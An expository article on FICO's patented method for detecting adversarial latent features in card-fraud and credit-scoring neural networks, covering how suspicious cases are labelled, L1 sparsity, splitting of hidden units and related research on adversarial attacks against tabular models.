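# Sparse hidden units for finding adversarial latent features in neural networks

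## What adversarial latent features are and why sparse units are used to find them

An adversarial latent feature is a combination of inputs that pushes a predictive model's score towards the outcome an attacker wants. The term comes from the patents of Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), an American analytics company that produces a consumer credit score and sells the Falcon software for screening card payments for fraud. In a method proposed by FICO inventors Scott Zoldi and Shafi Rahman, a bank finds these combinations by training a second neural network beside the model it wants to protect. The bank limits the number of connections inside the second network so that a person can read them, then looks at which hidden units respond to suspicious cases.

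### Weights, hidden units and latent features

A neural network turns a list of numbers into a score. For a card payment the list might hold the amount, the hours since the card's last use and some summaries of the cardholder's habits. These inputs feed a layer of hidden units, and the hidden units feed an output node that produces the score. Zoldi and Rahman (2021), in *System and method for generating explainable latent features of machine learning models*, set out the standard arithmetic. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and bends the total through a fixed curve:

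z = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the inputs, the w's from w₁ onwards are the weights, w₀ is the bias, and σ is the curve, often an S-shaped one that maps any total into the range from 0 to 1. The result, z, is the unit's activation for that case. Increasing an input raises the activation if its weight is positive, lowers it if the weight is negative, and has no effect if the weight is zero.

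The weights start at random and are set by training. The training software scores a batch of past cases, compares the scores with the known outcomes, adds up the errors and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the total. Nobody specifies what each hidden unit should compute. After many rounds, a unit responds to some relationship among the inputs that helped to reduce the errors, and this relationship is its latent feature. It is latent because no column of the data contains it. The data include an amount and a time gap, but the combination "large amount after a long gap" exists only in the weights.

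### The attacker's trade-off

Suppose a thief with a stolen card gets a $40 payment through but finds that $50 is blocked. The thief can give up, or change something else about the payment and try again. *Overly Optimistic Data Patterns And Learned Adversarial Latent Features* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2022) bases its account of attacks on the second option. The model under attack, called the decision model, scores each payment from 1 (least risky) to 999 (most risky). A larger amount raises the score, and a longer gap since the last purchase lowers it. These two effects can cancel, so a line of payments, from small ones in quick succession to large ones after a long wait, receives the same score.

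If, for example, every extra $10 adds 3 points to the score and every extra day of waiting takes off 5, a thief who wants $50 more at the same score has to wait three days longer. In a real network the hidden units are nonlinear, so this exchange rate varies, and on some stretches of the line the thief will have to wait much less for each extra dollar than on others.

A thief can find payments that the model wrongly approves without having access to the model. An outsider usually sees only whether a payment went through, but Zoldi and Rahman expect a capable attacker to train a simple model on a record of approvals and refusals. Once the attacker finds a combination of payment details that works, they repeat it across many stolen cards before the bank can react. The most profitable combinations tend to be those for which the bank had few or no past cases, because the decision model is then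 extrapolating from patterns that hold elsewhere.

Zoldi and Rahman's definition covers any combination of behaviour that leads to a less risky score, regardless of intent. Someone who buys a sofa with a credit card they haven't used for two months fits the amount-and-gap pattern, and the low score may be correct. An attacker could exploit an adversarial latent feature, but a payment that matches one is weak evidence of an attack, so the inventors also watch for bursts of matching payments before blocking anything. The less risky score that an attacker wants is low in fraud detection but high in a credit application.

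In FICO's method, the adversary is a person or gang outside the two models it uses. This differs from the two better-known uses of "adversarial" in machine learning. In image recognition, an adversarial example is a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice that still change the classifier's answer. The card thief has no reason to keep the change slight, since he wants the largest payment he can get, and the long wait is visible in the transaction record. In a generative adversarial network, the adversaries are two networks that improve by competing, one producing fakes and the other learning to tell them from real data. FICO's two models do not compete with each other.

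### Why a dense unit is hard to read

In a fully connected network, every input feeds every hidden unit. A network with n inputs, m hidden units and one output has n × m + m weights, excluding biases, so 30 inputs and 10 hidden units already need 310. The number of weights is a nuisance, but the worse problem is that each unit sums its inputs before applying its activation function, so very different cases can produce the same activation. One payment may score high on a unit because the amount is very large, and another because a moderate amount coincides with an unfamiliar merchant and an odd hour. An analyst cannot distinguish these cases by the activation alone, which is why Zoldi and Rahman call such features "black-box".

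In *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, a set of FICO slides on credit scoring, Nalborski (2025) shows how quickly a unit becomes harder to explain as it gains inputs. Nalborski sorts each input's contribution to a unit (its value times its weight) into three states: strongly negative, near the middle, or strongly positive. A unit with two inputs has 3² = 9 possible states, and an analyst can write a plain-English reason for each. Three inputs give 27 states and six give 729, which Nalborski considers too many for any human to write reasons for. Dividing each contribution into more than three states would make the count grow even faster.

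The method therefore sets an interpretability threshold, N, which is the largest number of inputs a hidden unit may have and still count as readable. FICO usually sets it at 2. The patent's justification is that people cannot effectively picture more than two dimensions. This is plausible, but it is based on common experience, not on a measurement of what analysts can follow. The amount-and-gap pattern fits within the limit. A hidden unit trained to detect it would have positive weights on both inputs, since it should respond when a large amount and a long gap occur together, and anyone could tell from those two weights what the unit detects.

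A network has connection sparsity when few non-zero weights lead into each hidden unit, and activity sparsity when few hidden units are active on any one case. Either can occur without the other. Units with only two inputs each may all respond to every payment, and a unit with a hundred inputs may be inactive on nearly all of them. Connection sparsity makes it easier to say what a unit computes, while activity sparsity reduces the number of units an analyst has to consult to explain a particular score.

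FICO has uses for both sparse connections and sparse activity. In the adversarial patent, Zoldi and Rahman call for hidden units with very few incoming connections. Nalborski's slides focus instead on what hidden units contribute to the output, because lenders must explain why they refuse credit and by convention give no more than three or four reasons. In one worked example, six hidden units contribute 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1. The method ranks these contributions by absolute value, uses the top three (−3.2, 2.3 and 1.2) as the reasons, and adjusts training so that most of the contribution comes from a few units. This is close to activity sparsity, although the remaining units can still be active.

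The best support for the idea that fewer connections make a network easier to take apart comes from language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. The researchers cut each network down to the smallest circuit, or working part, that could still perform a given simple task. Among models with similar general language performance, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Switching off only the nodes in these circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, which showed that the models relied on them. As the researchers made the weights sparser, activations in the network's main internal channel also became sparser, so weight sparsity can produce some activation sparsity even though the two are defined separately.

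A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies single weights. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so it is hard to say what the weight is for. In the weight-sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Counting only non-zero weights matters because sparse models have many zero weights, which are trivial to explain.

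None of this work used payment records. It makes FICO's general premise more credible, but it doesn't show whether two inputs is the right limit or whether the readable units in a fraud model would be the ones attackers exploit.

### The two-model arrangement

The bank scores a large set of past payments with its decision model, adding synthetic ones where real examples are scarce. It tags payments whose scores are improbably low for their characteristics as 1 (likely adversarial) and the rest as 0. The bank then trains the adversary detection model to predict the tags, while limiting each hidden unit to few inputs. One version does this by penalizing weights, and another by not allowing a unit to have two inputs that carry similar information. In the second version, which suits data with few payments tagged 1, the bank also discards units whose average activation is no higher on those payments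 than on the others. The remaining units represent the adversarial latent features. On live traffic, the bank looks for payments that the decision model scores as safe and the detection model scores as suspicious, and it steps in when a burst of such payments activates the same units.

With a separate detection model, the decision model can have whatever design predicts fraud best, even one without hidden units, such as an ensemble of decision trees, because the tags depend only on its inputs and scores. The detection model can also use different inputs. Zoldi and Rahman suggest deliberately including some, because a characteristic that the decision model doesn't use may help explain its errors.

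The drawback is that the detection model learns from tags that the bank derived from its own decision model's scores. A tag of 1 means that a score was unusual, but it doesn't confirm that a criminal was behind the payment.

### Where the method comes from

Most of the method's components predate it. In February 2012 FICO applied for a patent on fraud detection in markets that lack good historical data (Zoldi, Zhang and Jia, 2013, *Multi-layered Self-calibrating Analytics*). The model looks like a neural network, but each hidden unit is a small outlier detector that keeps updating its estimate of a normal value as payments arrive. Each unit draws its inputs from different groups of related variables, which is where the later rule against similar inputs comes from. The US patent office granted the patent, number 10,902,426, in January 2021 (Jia, Zhang and Zoldi, 2021, *Multi-layered self-calibrating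 analytics*).

The readable hidden units were developed for credit scoring. Lenders wanted the accuracy of neural networks. *Deep But Explainable*, a set of conference slides by Zoldi and Rahman (2019), shows machine learning beating a traditional scorecard by about 15% on a home-equity portfolio, using a standard measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad. But regulators expect lenders to be able to explain a refusal. FICO applied for its patent on explainable latent features in May 2018 and received it, as US 11,151,450, in October 2021. In *Deep Dive*, a FICO blog post, Zoldi presents the technique, without mentioning fraudsters, as a way for lenders to meet this expectation, either by using the neural network directly or by using its latent features in an ordinary scorecard.

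Zoldi and Rahman used the same kind of unit to counter attackers in a patent application dated 23 November 2020. It was granted as US 11,818,147 on 14 November 2023, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Shafi Ur Rahman*, a list of the inventor's patents. A second patent with the same title, US 12,323,440, followed on 3 June 2025. Its abstract, in Zoldi and Rahman (2025), *Overly optimistic data patterns and learned adversarial latent features*, is similar but ends with identifying the exploited feature and omits the blocking step. FICO has also filed a continuation, a further application that builds on the earlier ones. The patent office published it on 7 August 2025, and it was still pending that September, according to IPqwery's *Fair Isaac Corporation*, a register of the company's filings.

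In a press release of 14 October 2025, FICO (2025) announced that it had incorporated the method into Falcon Fraud Manager and a companion product, Fraud Predictor with Merchant Profiles. FICO's legal notice of which patents protect which products is consistent with this. It lists the 2023 grant under both products, along with the patents on self-calibrating models and explainable latent features, but does not list the 2025 grant. Both documents come from the seller, and neither includes a performance figure or an explanation of what "incorporated" means. It could mean a detector that blocks payments automatically, or something much more modest.

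The patents don't show how well the method works. To obtain a patent, an applicant has to persuade an examiner that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and describe it well enough for a specialist to build it. The examiner does not run it on data. IP Author's *Prosecution Insights* reproduces a refusal of another applicant's claims to a way of flagging adversarial outputs. The objection is that the claims amount to an abstract idea, which has no bearing on how many attacks the system would catch. In FICO's *The Power of 10*, Zoldi says patents "demonstrate the novelty" of the company's inventions, which is about right. The adversarial patent is good evidence of what FICO's inventors had worked out by November 2020, but Zoldi and Rahman call their solution "reliable" without reporting a detection rate or a count of false alarms.

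## Labelling the cases the detector learns from

A bank rarely has a list of payments on which a criminal fooled its decision model, so the labels for the adversary detection model have to come from the decision model's own scores. Zoldi and Rahman assign them by comparing each payment's score with the scores of payments that share a characteristic, such as a similar size or time gap.

### From scores to tags

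The bank first divides the range of every input into bins. One bin for the payment amount might run from $1,000 to $1,100. The bank then counts how often each score occurs among the payments in a bin and turns the counts into probabilities:

P(score j | bin i) = Cᵢⱼ / (Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε)

Cᵢⱼ is the number of payments in bin i that received score j, and the sum is the number of payments in bin i with any score. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a bin is empty. Each input has its own table.

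Suppose 10,000 past payments fall between $1,000 and $1,100, and only one of them scores 10, close to the least risky end of the scale. P is then 1/10,000, or 0.01%. A score this low suggests that something else about the payment cancelled out the effect of the large amount.

The same payment also has a time gap, a type of merchant and so on, and the table for each input gives its own probability for a score of 10. The payment's likelihood, L, is the smallest of these probabilities:

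L(T) = min over all inputs f of P(score of T | bin of f that T falls in)

If the probabilities are 0.01% for the amount, 2% for the gap and 0.5% for the merchant type, L is 0.01%. Because L is the minimum, one input that badly mismatches the score makes L low, even if the score looks ordinary beside the other inputs.

Finally, the bank picks a threshold and labels every payment with an L below it as 1. At a threshold of 0.05%, the payment above gets a 1. Zoldi and Rahman give two versions of this step. The patent's description requires only a low L, but its claims, the numbered paragraphs that set out what the patent legally covers, also require a low score. The second version makes more sense, since a $3 payment that scores 990 is also improbable, but a high score doesn't help a thief. For credit applications, the score must be high instead.

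Zoldi and Rahman don't recommend a threshold, and no single value of L would suit every bank, because the right value depends on how finely the bank divides the scores. With 999 separate scores, the average probability in a table is about 0.1%, so 0.01% is only ten times rarer than average. If the bank groups the scores into 20 bands, the average is 5%, so 0.01% is 500 times rarer than average.

### Synthetic payments and the choice of model

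Historical data contain few adversarial payments, so Zoldi and Rahman suggest adding synthetic ones. The bank starts from the decision model's training data, or a sample from another period, and generates synthetic payments that resemble it. It scores the combined set with the decision model and computes L for every payment. Nobody has to decide whether a synthetic payment is fraudulent, because the tag depends only on the inputs and the score.

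The inventors ask for synthetic data that match the original on each input and in how the inputs vary together. This keeps absurd payments out, but it fits the purpose poorly, because a generator that copies the original closely will put most of its payments where the bank already has plenty and few in the thinly covered regions that attackers look for.

It is also hard to generate synthetic data that closely matches real data. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, tested four generators on a public set of 590,540 online card payments. Sajja split the real data randomly in half and measured how much the halves differed in the timing of fraud, the length of its bursts and how often it triggered common fraud rules. The generated data differed from the real data 24 to 39 times as much as the two halves differed from each other. One generator,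 at its default setting, cut the share of fraud from 3.5% to about 0.03%, which Sajja fixed by specifying how many fraudulent rows to produce.

Part of the timing failure comes from the test. The generators produce separate rows with no card attached, so Sajja had to assign the rows to made-up cards at random, which would scramble any sequence. A bank can avoid some of this problem by generating finished model inputs, with "hours since last use" as one column among many, but not by generating raw payments and then computing the inputs from them.

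The bank chooses what kind of detector to train based on how many payments are tagged 1. If there are enough, it trains an ordinary neural network to predict the tags. If there are too few, such a network could be right nearly every time by always predicting 0, so Zoldi and Rahman switch to a semi-supervised model, which fixes its hidden units by design and uses the tags later to choose among them. They don't say how many tagged payments are enough. The bank partly controls the number, since a stricter threshold tags fewer payments. Among a million payments, a rule that tags 1% yields 10,000 examples, and one that tags 0.001% yields ten.

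### Errors in the tags

A tag of 1 marks an improbable score, not a confirmed attack, so some tagged payments will come from honest customers. In the abstract of the patent granted in June 2025, Zoldi and Rahman replace "likely adversarial" with "belonging to a first class", which is closer to what the tag measures. A bank could check how well the tag indicates fraud by waiting for customers to dispute payments, then comparing the fraud rate among tagged payments with the rate among untagged payments that scored equally low. The patent does not mention such a check.

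Some attacks will also go untagged because they are common. If the decision model has always given low scores to large payments at a certain kind of shop, the tables will record those scores as normal, even if thieves have exploited the weakness for years. Attacks don't have to look statistically unusual. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran two standard attacks on six datasets. The share of altered cases that a statistical test flagged as outliers ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on the dataset.

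Rare inputs cause a different problem. If no past payment falls in a bin, P is 0 for every score, so L is 0 and a low-scoring payment there is labelled 1 only because it is new. This can happen when the bank applies the tables to a different dataset from the one it used to build them, or to synthetic payments it left out of the counts. Bins with few payments have much the same problem, because most of their score cells are empty.

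If the tables do include the payment in question, thin bins cause the opposite error. A payment that shares its bin with four others can't have a probability much below 20%, because it contributes one of the five counts itself. Ignoring the negligible effect of ε, a bin would need at least 2,000 payments to produce a tag at a threshold of 0.05%. The tables would then be least sensitive to rare payments, the kind that attackers favour. Adding a small count to every cell, or merging thin bins, would reduce both errors. Zoldi and Rahman allow other ways of estimating the probabilities, so their method could accommodate either change.

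The minimum creates too many tags when a model has many inputs. Suppose a payment has an independent 1% chance, for each input, of landing in a cell below the threshold. The chance of landing in at least one such cell is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with ten inputs and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, with 100, so most payments would then count as improbable. The true figure should be lower because real inputs overlap and all the tables use the same score. The claims also require a low score, which removes many more payments. The bank can also set the threshold by rank, such as by tagging the 0.1% of payments with the lowest L. That controls the number of tags, but a payment can still be tagged because it falls in an improbable cell in just one table out of a hundred.

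Finally, a table for one input can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Islam (2025), in *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)*, demonstrates this on two artificial datasets. In one, the normal points lie along a line and two outliers lie well off it, though neither has an unusual value on either axis. A detector with a separate histogram for each input gave the outliers low scores, but one with two-dimensional histograms found them.

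FICO's tables are less limited than this, because the score in each table depends on all the inputs. If large payments seldom score 10, one that scores 10 because of a long time gap stands out in the amount table. But suppose 5% of large payments score 10 because they go to shops the cardholder uses regularly, and 8% of payments after a long gap score 10 because they are small. A large payment after a long gap at an unfamiliar shop could then score 10 without looking unusual in either table, even if the bank had never seen that combination.

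Tables for pairs of inputs would catch some of these cases, but a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs. Each table spreads the same payments over far more cells, and the minimum is taken over thousands of probabilities. On 17 benchmark datasets, Islam found that adding pairs improved detection on ten and worsened it on six, with one tie. Performance rose from 0.70 to 0.85 on one dataset and fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

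### Generated attacks as labels

A bank could instead take payments that its decision model catches and alter them until the model lets them through. It can tag each payment that gets through as 1 more confidently, because it knows the original payment and has seen the change fool the model. The hard part is finding changes that a real attacker could make.

Many attack algorithms come from image recognition, where any pixel can be changed slightly. Applied to a table, they may produce impossible values, such as a card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, give such cases less weight when they measure how robust a model is. A case keeps its full weight up to a certain distance from the original, and its weight then falls steadily to a tenth at twice that distance. Impossible categories add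 to the distance only once a case has passed the limit, so an invalid case close to the original still counts in full. That is tolerable in an average, but a bank using the cases as training labels would do better to discard invalid ones or avoid generating them.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that last choice in *FraudBench*. They trained neural networks on public financial datasets and attacked them in ten small steps, each moving the inputs in the direction that most increased the network's error. No input could move more than 0.1 units on the processed scale. They then compared ways of enforcing the rules that a genuine record obeys, such as the rule that a loan's monthly instalment must agree with its amount, interest rate and term.

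One approach ran the attack without constraints and discarded invalid records at the end. Another repaired the record after every step, recalculating the instalment or restoring a single card type. The strictest approach also froze inputs that an attacker can't change, such as credit-bureau data. The counts below are of valid records that changed the network's prediction, averaged over three runs.

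| How the attack handled the rules | Lending Club loans | Online card payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records at the end | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair, and freeze inputs the attacker can't change | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, filtering afterwards would have left a bank with about four usable examples, and the bank might have concluded that its model was safe. Building the rules into the attack produced over 700 times as many. Freezing inputs raised the count further, apparently because the attack no longer broke other rules. The share of valid records rose from 78% to 100%. On the online payment data, freezing inputs removed nearly all the successes, since the network relied heavily on information that Zeng and colleagues assumed a thief couldn't alter. Labels made without that restriction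 would have trained a detector to look for attacks that almost nobody could carry out.

These counts include every changed prediction, not just those that give useful labels. Some may be good loans that the attack turned into predicted defaults, which no applicant would want. The limit of 0.1 also doesn't account for how difficult or expensive a change is for the attacker. Waiting another week and finding a second stolen card might be equally small changes on the processed scale.

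A thief chooses the amount and time of a payment but can't directly set an input such as average spending over the past month. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) therefore altered raw card transactions and recalculated the model's inputs from them. Training on these attacks prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attack and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack.

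Zeng and colleagues also found that training on generated attacks helped. Under the strictest attack on the loan data, it raised the network's score from 0.105 to 0.316 on a measure of how well a model ranks the rare bad cases above the rest. Clipping values more than three standard deviations from the average, a crude defence against improbable inputs, left the score at 0.105. But they trained and tested with the same kind of attack, so the network may have learned to recognize the attack algorithm.

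*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. The study used 396,030 peer-to-peer loans and let attacks change only six inputs that applicants might manipulate, including income, debts and loan purpose. An ordinary neural network scored 0.901 on unaltered loans, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and 0.873 under a one-step attack. After training on that attack, the network scored 0.952 against it, well above its score on unaltered loans. The attack could make defaults easier to predict only by leaving a trace, and Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that the network learned to recognize the fixed size of the change. Accuracy on repaid loans was identical with and without the attack, which suggests that the attack altered only the defaults, so signs of alteration identified them.

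The same network scored 0.852 against random extreme values, which left no such trace. This was no better than the ordinary network's 0.855. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even scores of 0.912 against the one-step attack and 0.867 against random extreme values.

An adversary detection model would be especially prone to this shortcut, because its task is to separate payments tagged 1 from payments tagged 0. If every payment tagged 1 came from the same attack algorithm, the hidden units could represent the trace that algorithm leaves, and they would look just as readable as units that had found a real weakness. Using a mix of attack algorithms should help. The bank could also include failed attacks, which are payments it altered in the same way but the decision model still caught, and tag them 0. The trace would then appear under both tags, so the detector would have to learn what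 made the successful attacks work.

FICO's tables avoid this particular shortcut and are far easier to build than generated attacks, which require someone to write down the rules of a valid payment and decide what a thief can change. The attack in the table above also needs a model whose error changes smoothly with its inputs, so it does not work on ordinary decision trees. Slower attacks that only query the model's scores can be used instead. None of these studies trained the same detector on both kinds of label, so it is unclear how much better a detector would do with the generated labels.

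## Limiting the inputs to each hidden unit

Once its payments are tagged, the bank can train the detector. If enough payments are tagged 1, the bank uses a penalty on weights to keep the hidden units readable. Otherwise, it uses a rule against similar inputs.

### The L1 penalty

The penalty that Zoldi and Rahman choose for the detector is the lasso, or L1 penalty. It adds a charge for the total size of the weights to the ordinary training cost, C₀, which measures how far the predictions are from the tags. Their earlier patent on explainable latent features describes the new cost:

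C = C₀ + (λ/p) Σ|w|

Here p is the number of records used in an update, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. Each training step then changes a weight as follows:

w′ = w − η ∂C₀/∂w − (ηλ/p) sgn(w)

The learning rate, η, sets the step size, and sgn(w) is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The middle term is the usual correction for errors. The last term moves every weight towards zero by the same amount.

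If η is 0.1 and λ/p is 0.02, that amount is 0.002 per step. A weight of 0.5 loses 0.4% of its value, while a weight of 0.01 loses 20% and would reach zero in five steps. A weight stays above zero only if the error term keeps pushing it back up, which happens when the connection helps predict the tags.

The older L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so each step shrinks every weight by a percentage of its current value. At 0.4% per step, a weight of 0.01 would still be about 0.00018 after 1,000 steps, and it would never reach zero. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) uses L1 instead for this reason. *Structural Compositional Function Networks* (2026) also uses L1, to produce a sparse map of which inputs interact.

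The penalty depends on the size of the weight, which in turn depends on the input's units. If a bank records amounts in cents instead of dollars, a weight 100 times smaller has the same effect, and the penalty is also 100 times smaller. Zoldi and Rahman therefore rescale each input first, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

The penalty makes rare patterns harder to learn because C₀ is an average over all the training payments. Suppose ten payments in a million show a certain attack pattern. Even if each contributed a gradient of 10 to a weight, the average gradient would be only 0.0001, far below the 0.02 needed to overcome the penalty above. If the bank trained instead on 1,000 tagged and 1,000 untagged payments, including the same ten, the average would be 0.05 and the weight could grow. Sampling this way, or counting errors on tagged payments more heavily,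 matters more with the penalty than without it.

In *Fighting Bias*, FICO trained networks on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The dense network used race and gender, but the version with at most two inputs per hidden unit dropped both. FICO hypothesizes that the penalty removes weaker relationships and keeps the strongest. Dropping race and gender was desirable, but in a fraud detector the penalty might remove a weaker relationship that is a sign of an attack.

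### Getting weights to exactly zero

The update rule above rarely produces a weight of exactly zero. For example, if an input has no effect on the errors and its weight is 0.001, a step of 0.002 moves the weight past zero to −0.001. The next step moves it back to 0.001, and it keeps switching sign until training ends.

Soft-thresholding solves this by splitting the step in two. The software first makes the usual correction for errors, which gives a provisional weight u, and then applies

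w′ = sgn(u) × max(|u| − ηλ/p, 0)

A provisional weight of 0.5 becomes 0.498, as before, but any provisional weight between −0.002 and 0.002 becomes exactly zero. A weight at zero stays there unless the gradient of the error exceeds λ/p, which is 0.02 in this example.

Zoldi and Rahman give the plain update rule and describe many of the resulting weights as "near zero", but they count a unit's "non-zero" inputs to decide whether it is readable. A bank that follows the patent literally would have to choose a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero. For example, a unit with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02 has two inputs if the cut-off is 0.05 and three if it is 0.01.

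The small weight may also matter more than it seems. Payment amounts are very uneven, and a rare one could be 50 standard deviations above the average. Multiplied by 0.02, it adds 1 to the unit's total, while an input one standard deviation above average adds only 0.8 through the weight of 0.8. Thieves want extreme amounts, so a connection that is negligible on ordinary payments could dominate the total during an attack. The bank should set such weights to exactly zero and retest the detector, so that it runs the same network its analysts examined.

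### The rescaling loophole

Whether the penalty works also depends on which weights it covers. Zoldi and Rahman describe it as a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, but their stated aim is to shrink the connections between inputs and hidden units. If the bank penalized only the weights on those connections, training could reduce the penalty without removing any of them.

The clearest case is a ReLU unit, which outputs its total if this is positive and zero otherwise. The patent permits this type and calls it a "rectifier". Suppose a unit has input weights of 2 and 1 and an output weight of 3. Dividing its input weights and bias by ten makes its activation ten times smaller, and raising its output weight to 30 compensates exactly. The network computes the same scores as before, but the penalty on the input weights has fallen from 3 to 0.3.

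Training could use this to shrink all the input weights in every unit together instead of removing the less useful ones. A fixed cut-off would then be misleading too, because a tiny input weight can still have a large effect if the unit's output weight is huge.

Penalizing the output weights as well prevents a unit from avoiding the penalty by rescaling its weights. The penalty for the unit above would be 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 before rescaling and 0.2 + 0.1 + 30 = 30.3 after it. A unit with an S-shaped activation function can't be rescaled exactly, because the curve flattens at both ends. But the curve is nearly straight in the middle, so a unit that stays in that range can get most of the same benefit from rescaling.

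### Splitting units that are still too complex

Even with a working penalty, some hidden units will keep more than N inputs. A heavier penalty would reduce them further but would also remove useful connections elsewhere. Zoldi and Rahman instead replace each of these units with a small network of its own:

1. Train a fully connected network on the labelled data.
2. Add the L1 penalty, so that most of the weights into the hidden units shrink towards zero.
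3. Keep every unit that has no more than N inputs.
4. For each remaining unit, train a new network under the same penalty. Its inputs are the ones that still feed the unit, and its target is the unit's activation on each training case.
5. Repeat the process for any unit in the new network that has more than N inputs.

The patent's example has six inputs and three hidden units. After the penalty, the units have one, two and four inputs, so with N set at 2, only the third needs splitting. In their 2019 FICO slides, Zoldi and Rahman illustrate the example with mortgage data. The third unit depends on the percentage of the borrower's accounts never in arrears, the number ever 60 days overdue, the number of revolving accounts with a balance of at least $500 and the total number of accounts. In the new training set, the target is the third unit's activation, which is 0.41 for a borrower with values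 of 77.8, 0, 3 and 9 for these inputs.

The first split produces one unit that is still too complex and one readable unit, which combines the percentage never in arrears with the number ever overdue. Splitting the complex unit gives one unit that combines the percentage never in arrears with the revolving balances, and another that uses only the number of accounts. After both splits, five readable units have replaced the original three.

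The slides' final network still includes the original third unit, but one level up, where it combines the outputs of the new units. FICO describes the result as a deep network with an unusual architecture in which every node is interpretable. This is true of the units connected directly to the inputs, but an attack that depended on all four inputs would show up only in the unit that combines their outputs.

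Splitting a unit could satisfy the threshold without explaining anything. Suppose a unit applies its activation function to the sum a + b + c + d. One new unit could compute a + b and another c + d, both in the nearly linear range of their activation functions, and the unit above could add the results and apply the original function to the total. Each new unit has only two inputs, but the analyst still has to understand a four-way combination. Analysts therefore need to check how the network uses the new units as well as their inputs.

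The splitting is not guaranteed to end. A network trained to imitate a four-input unit may itself contain a four-input unit, and raising the penalty to prevent this makes the imitation less accurate. Each round can also introduce new errors. The imitation will tend to be least accurate on unusual payments, because they have little effect on its average error, so a bank should compare the final network with the original separately on high-scoring and rare payments.

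Zoldi and Rahman say that the simplification causes no perceptible loss of predictive power, but they warn that it can prevent the network from making subtle distinctions within small groups. To address this, they divide the cases into segments that produce similar patterns of activation in the dense network, then train a separate simplified network for each segment. This restores some flexibility, but analysts then have several sets of units to interpret. It also leaves fewer tagged payments for each network. With 300 tagged payments and five segments, each network would have an average of 60.

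### First-to-saturate

FICO has also developed a way to choose inputs by how strongly they drive a unit. Nalborski (2023) presents the method in *First-to-Saturate Principle for Consistent Explanations of Neural Networks* as a way to explain credit decisions. It uses tanh units, which map any total input into the range from −1 to 1. A unit saturates when its activation is so close to either end that more input barely changes it. With a threshold of 0.95, a unit saturates once its total input passes about 1.83 in either direction.

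For each training case, the method ranks a unit's inputs by the absolute size of their contributions (value times weight) and adds the contributions, largest first, until the unit saturates. In one of Nalborski's examples, three inputs bring the activation to 0.956. Another three raise it only to 0.964, so the method treats them as unnecessary. The method then finds the ranked list that most often saturates the unit across all training cases. In another example, a list of three inputs accounts for more than 95% of saturations.

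The software then removes the unit's other connections and trains only the remaining weights. Nalborski illustrates this with a network of 144 inputs and 15 hidden units, each connected to every input at first. Afterwards each unit has a list of six to eight inputs, which reduces the total from 2,160 connections to 102. The example is probably invented, since some lists contain the same input twice and one includes input 144, although the inputs are numbered from 0 to 143. It illustrates the kind of reduction FICO intends but is poor evidence of what the method achieves on real data.

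Six to eight inputs also exceed FICO's usual threshold of two. In later slides, Nalborski reduces the number to two or three through the splitting procedure or extra constraints on the weights. First-to-saturate could still be a useful first step, since a unit with seven inputs has only 21 possible pairs of inputs, compared with 10,296 for a unit with 144.

When the trained network scores a new case, it goes down the list of inputs only until the unit saturates. In Nalborski's example, two inputs are enough, so the network leaves out the third input's contribution of −0.8. If the first two contributions add up to 1.9, the activation is 0.956, but including the third would reduce the total to 1.1 and the activation to 0.80. Stopping early is an awkward choice for an adversary detector, because the attacks it looks for often involve one input offsetting another.

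Saturation also slows training. At an activation of 0.95, the tanh curve is about a tenth as steep as at zero, so errors produce much smaller corrections to the weights. A US patent examiner cited earlier research on this problem in a non-final refusal of FICO's claims to the method, according to Prosecution Insights' *First-to-Saturate Single Modal Latent Feature Activation for Explanation of Machine Learning Models*. The examiner found that the method would have been obvious from two earlier papers, one on training deep networks and one on sparsity.

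### Factor groups when tags are scarce

When the bank has only a handful of tagged payments, it uses the semi-supervised model instead, which Zoldi and Rahman call a multi-layered self-calibrating model. The bank puts inputs that carry similar information in the same factor group and allows each hidden unit at most one input from each group. It can base the groups on expert knowledge or on statistical measures of shared information.

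In their 2012 application, Zoldi and colleagues explain why the rule is needed with the example of a model that has 12 inputs related to the payment amount. A unit that received many of them would respond to high spending in general and flag too many honest customers. Taking one input from each group forces a unit to combine different kinds of information, such as an amount and a time gap.

The number of possible units grows quickly. With five groups of four inputs, a unit has five options for each group (one of the four inputs, or none), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, or 3,124 without the empty one. Only 180 of them have one or two inputs (20 with one and 160 with two). Units picked at random from the full set would have four inputs on average, so the bank needs a separate limit of two.

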